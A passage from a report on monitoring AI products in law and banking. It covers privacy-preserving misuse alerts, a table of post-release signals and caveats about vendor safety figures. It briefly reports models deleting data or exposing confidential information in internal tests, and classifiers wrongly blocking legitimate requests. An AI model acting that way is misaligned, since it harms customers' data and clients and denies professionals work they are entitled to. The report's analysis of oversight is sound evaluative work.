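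Appeals are difficult for the same reason. If OpenAI acts on an alert from Private Safety Processing, the customer can investigate with its own records and choose to share relevant ones with OpenAI. A law firm might need its client's permission to share them, so it could have evidence that clears it but not be allowed to show it to OpenAI.

### Signals to watch after release

The table compares five signals with published figures. Most of the figures come from tests or cover a developer's whole business, so they are weak evidence of how often something goes wrong in a single domain product.

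| Signal | Published evidence | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | Anthropic's August changes cut the biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests | The share of legitimate requests blocked in each profession |
| Confirmed misuse | Customers who broke Anthropic's policy or terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | Confirmed cases for each product, including those under zero data retention |
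| Domain errors | Astra for Law failed 46% of its launch test | Serious errors in real work, and how many got past human review |
| Stolen accounts | Anthropic confirms that some misuse involved stolen business credentials | The number of thefts and the time taken to discover them |
| Changes after a model is replaced | OpenAI reports 89% fewer unintended outcomes for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol | Results for the old and new models on the same professional tasks |

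The announcements of the two new monitoring systems don't give false-alarm rates or counts of confirmed misuse or stolen accounts. Once customers hold the logs, they may be the only ones who can supply some of these numbers. A bank could report that it received 40 alerts in a month and confirmed two of them without revealing anything about its clients. The total number of conversations would also be useful, because 40 alerts would probably be a much higher rate at a small firm than at a bank with 50,000 users.

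Changes in these counts can be hard to interpret. Confirmed misuse can rise because misuse has become more common or because a new monitor is catching cases that were previously missed. Complaints about wrongful blocks can fall because the classifier has improved or because lawyers have gone back to another tool.

The 89% reduction from Sol to Astra comes from OpenAI's internal test of hard business scenarios, in which a model might expose confidential information or delete data. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so Astra could have failed 1.1% of the scenarios (if Sol failed 10%) or 0.11% (if Sol failed 1%). OpenAI also reports that Astra had 74.7% fewer unintended outcomes than Claude Fable 5.1. Together, the figures imply that Fable 5.1 had about 43% as many as Sol (0.11 ÷ 0.253), so a bank using Sol could have reduced the problem substantially by changing supplier.

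A safer model can be worse at the customer's work. GPT-6 Sol passed far fewer legal research questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a firm that watched only for unauthorised actions would have missed the drop. OpenAI also made the cause of errors harder to trace in November, when it updated Astra for Law and opened it to new customers on the same day. If lawyers reported more errors in December, the cause could be the new version or less experienced users. OpenAI could have told these causes apart by giving the update to the original firms a few weeks earlier.
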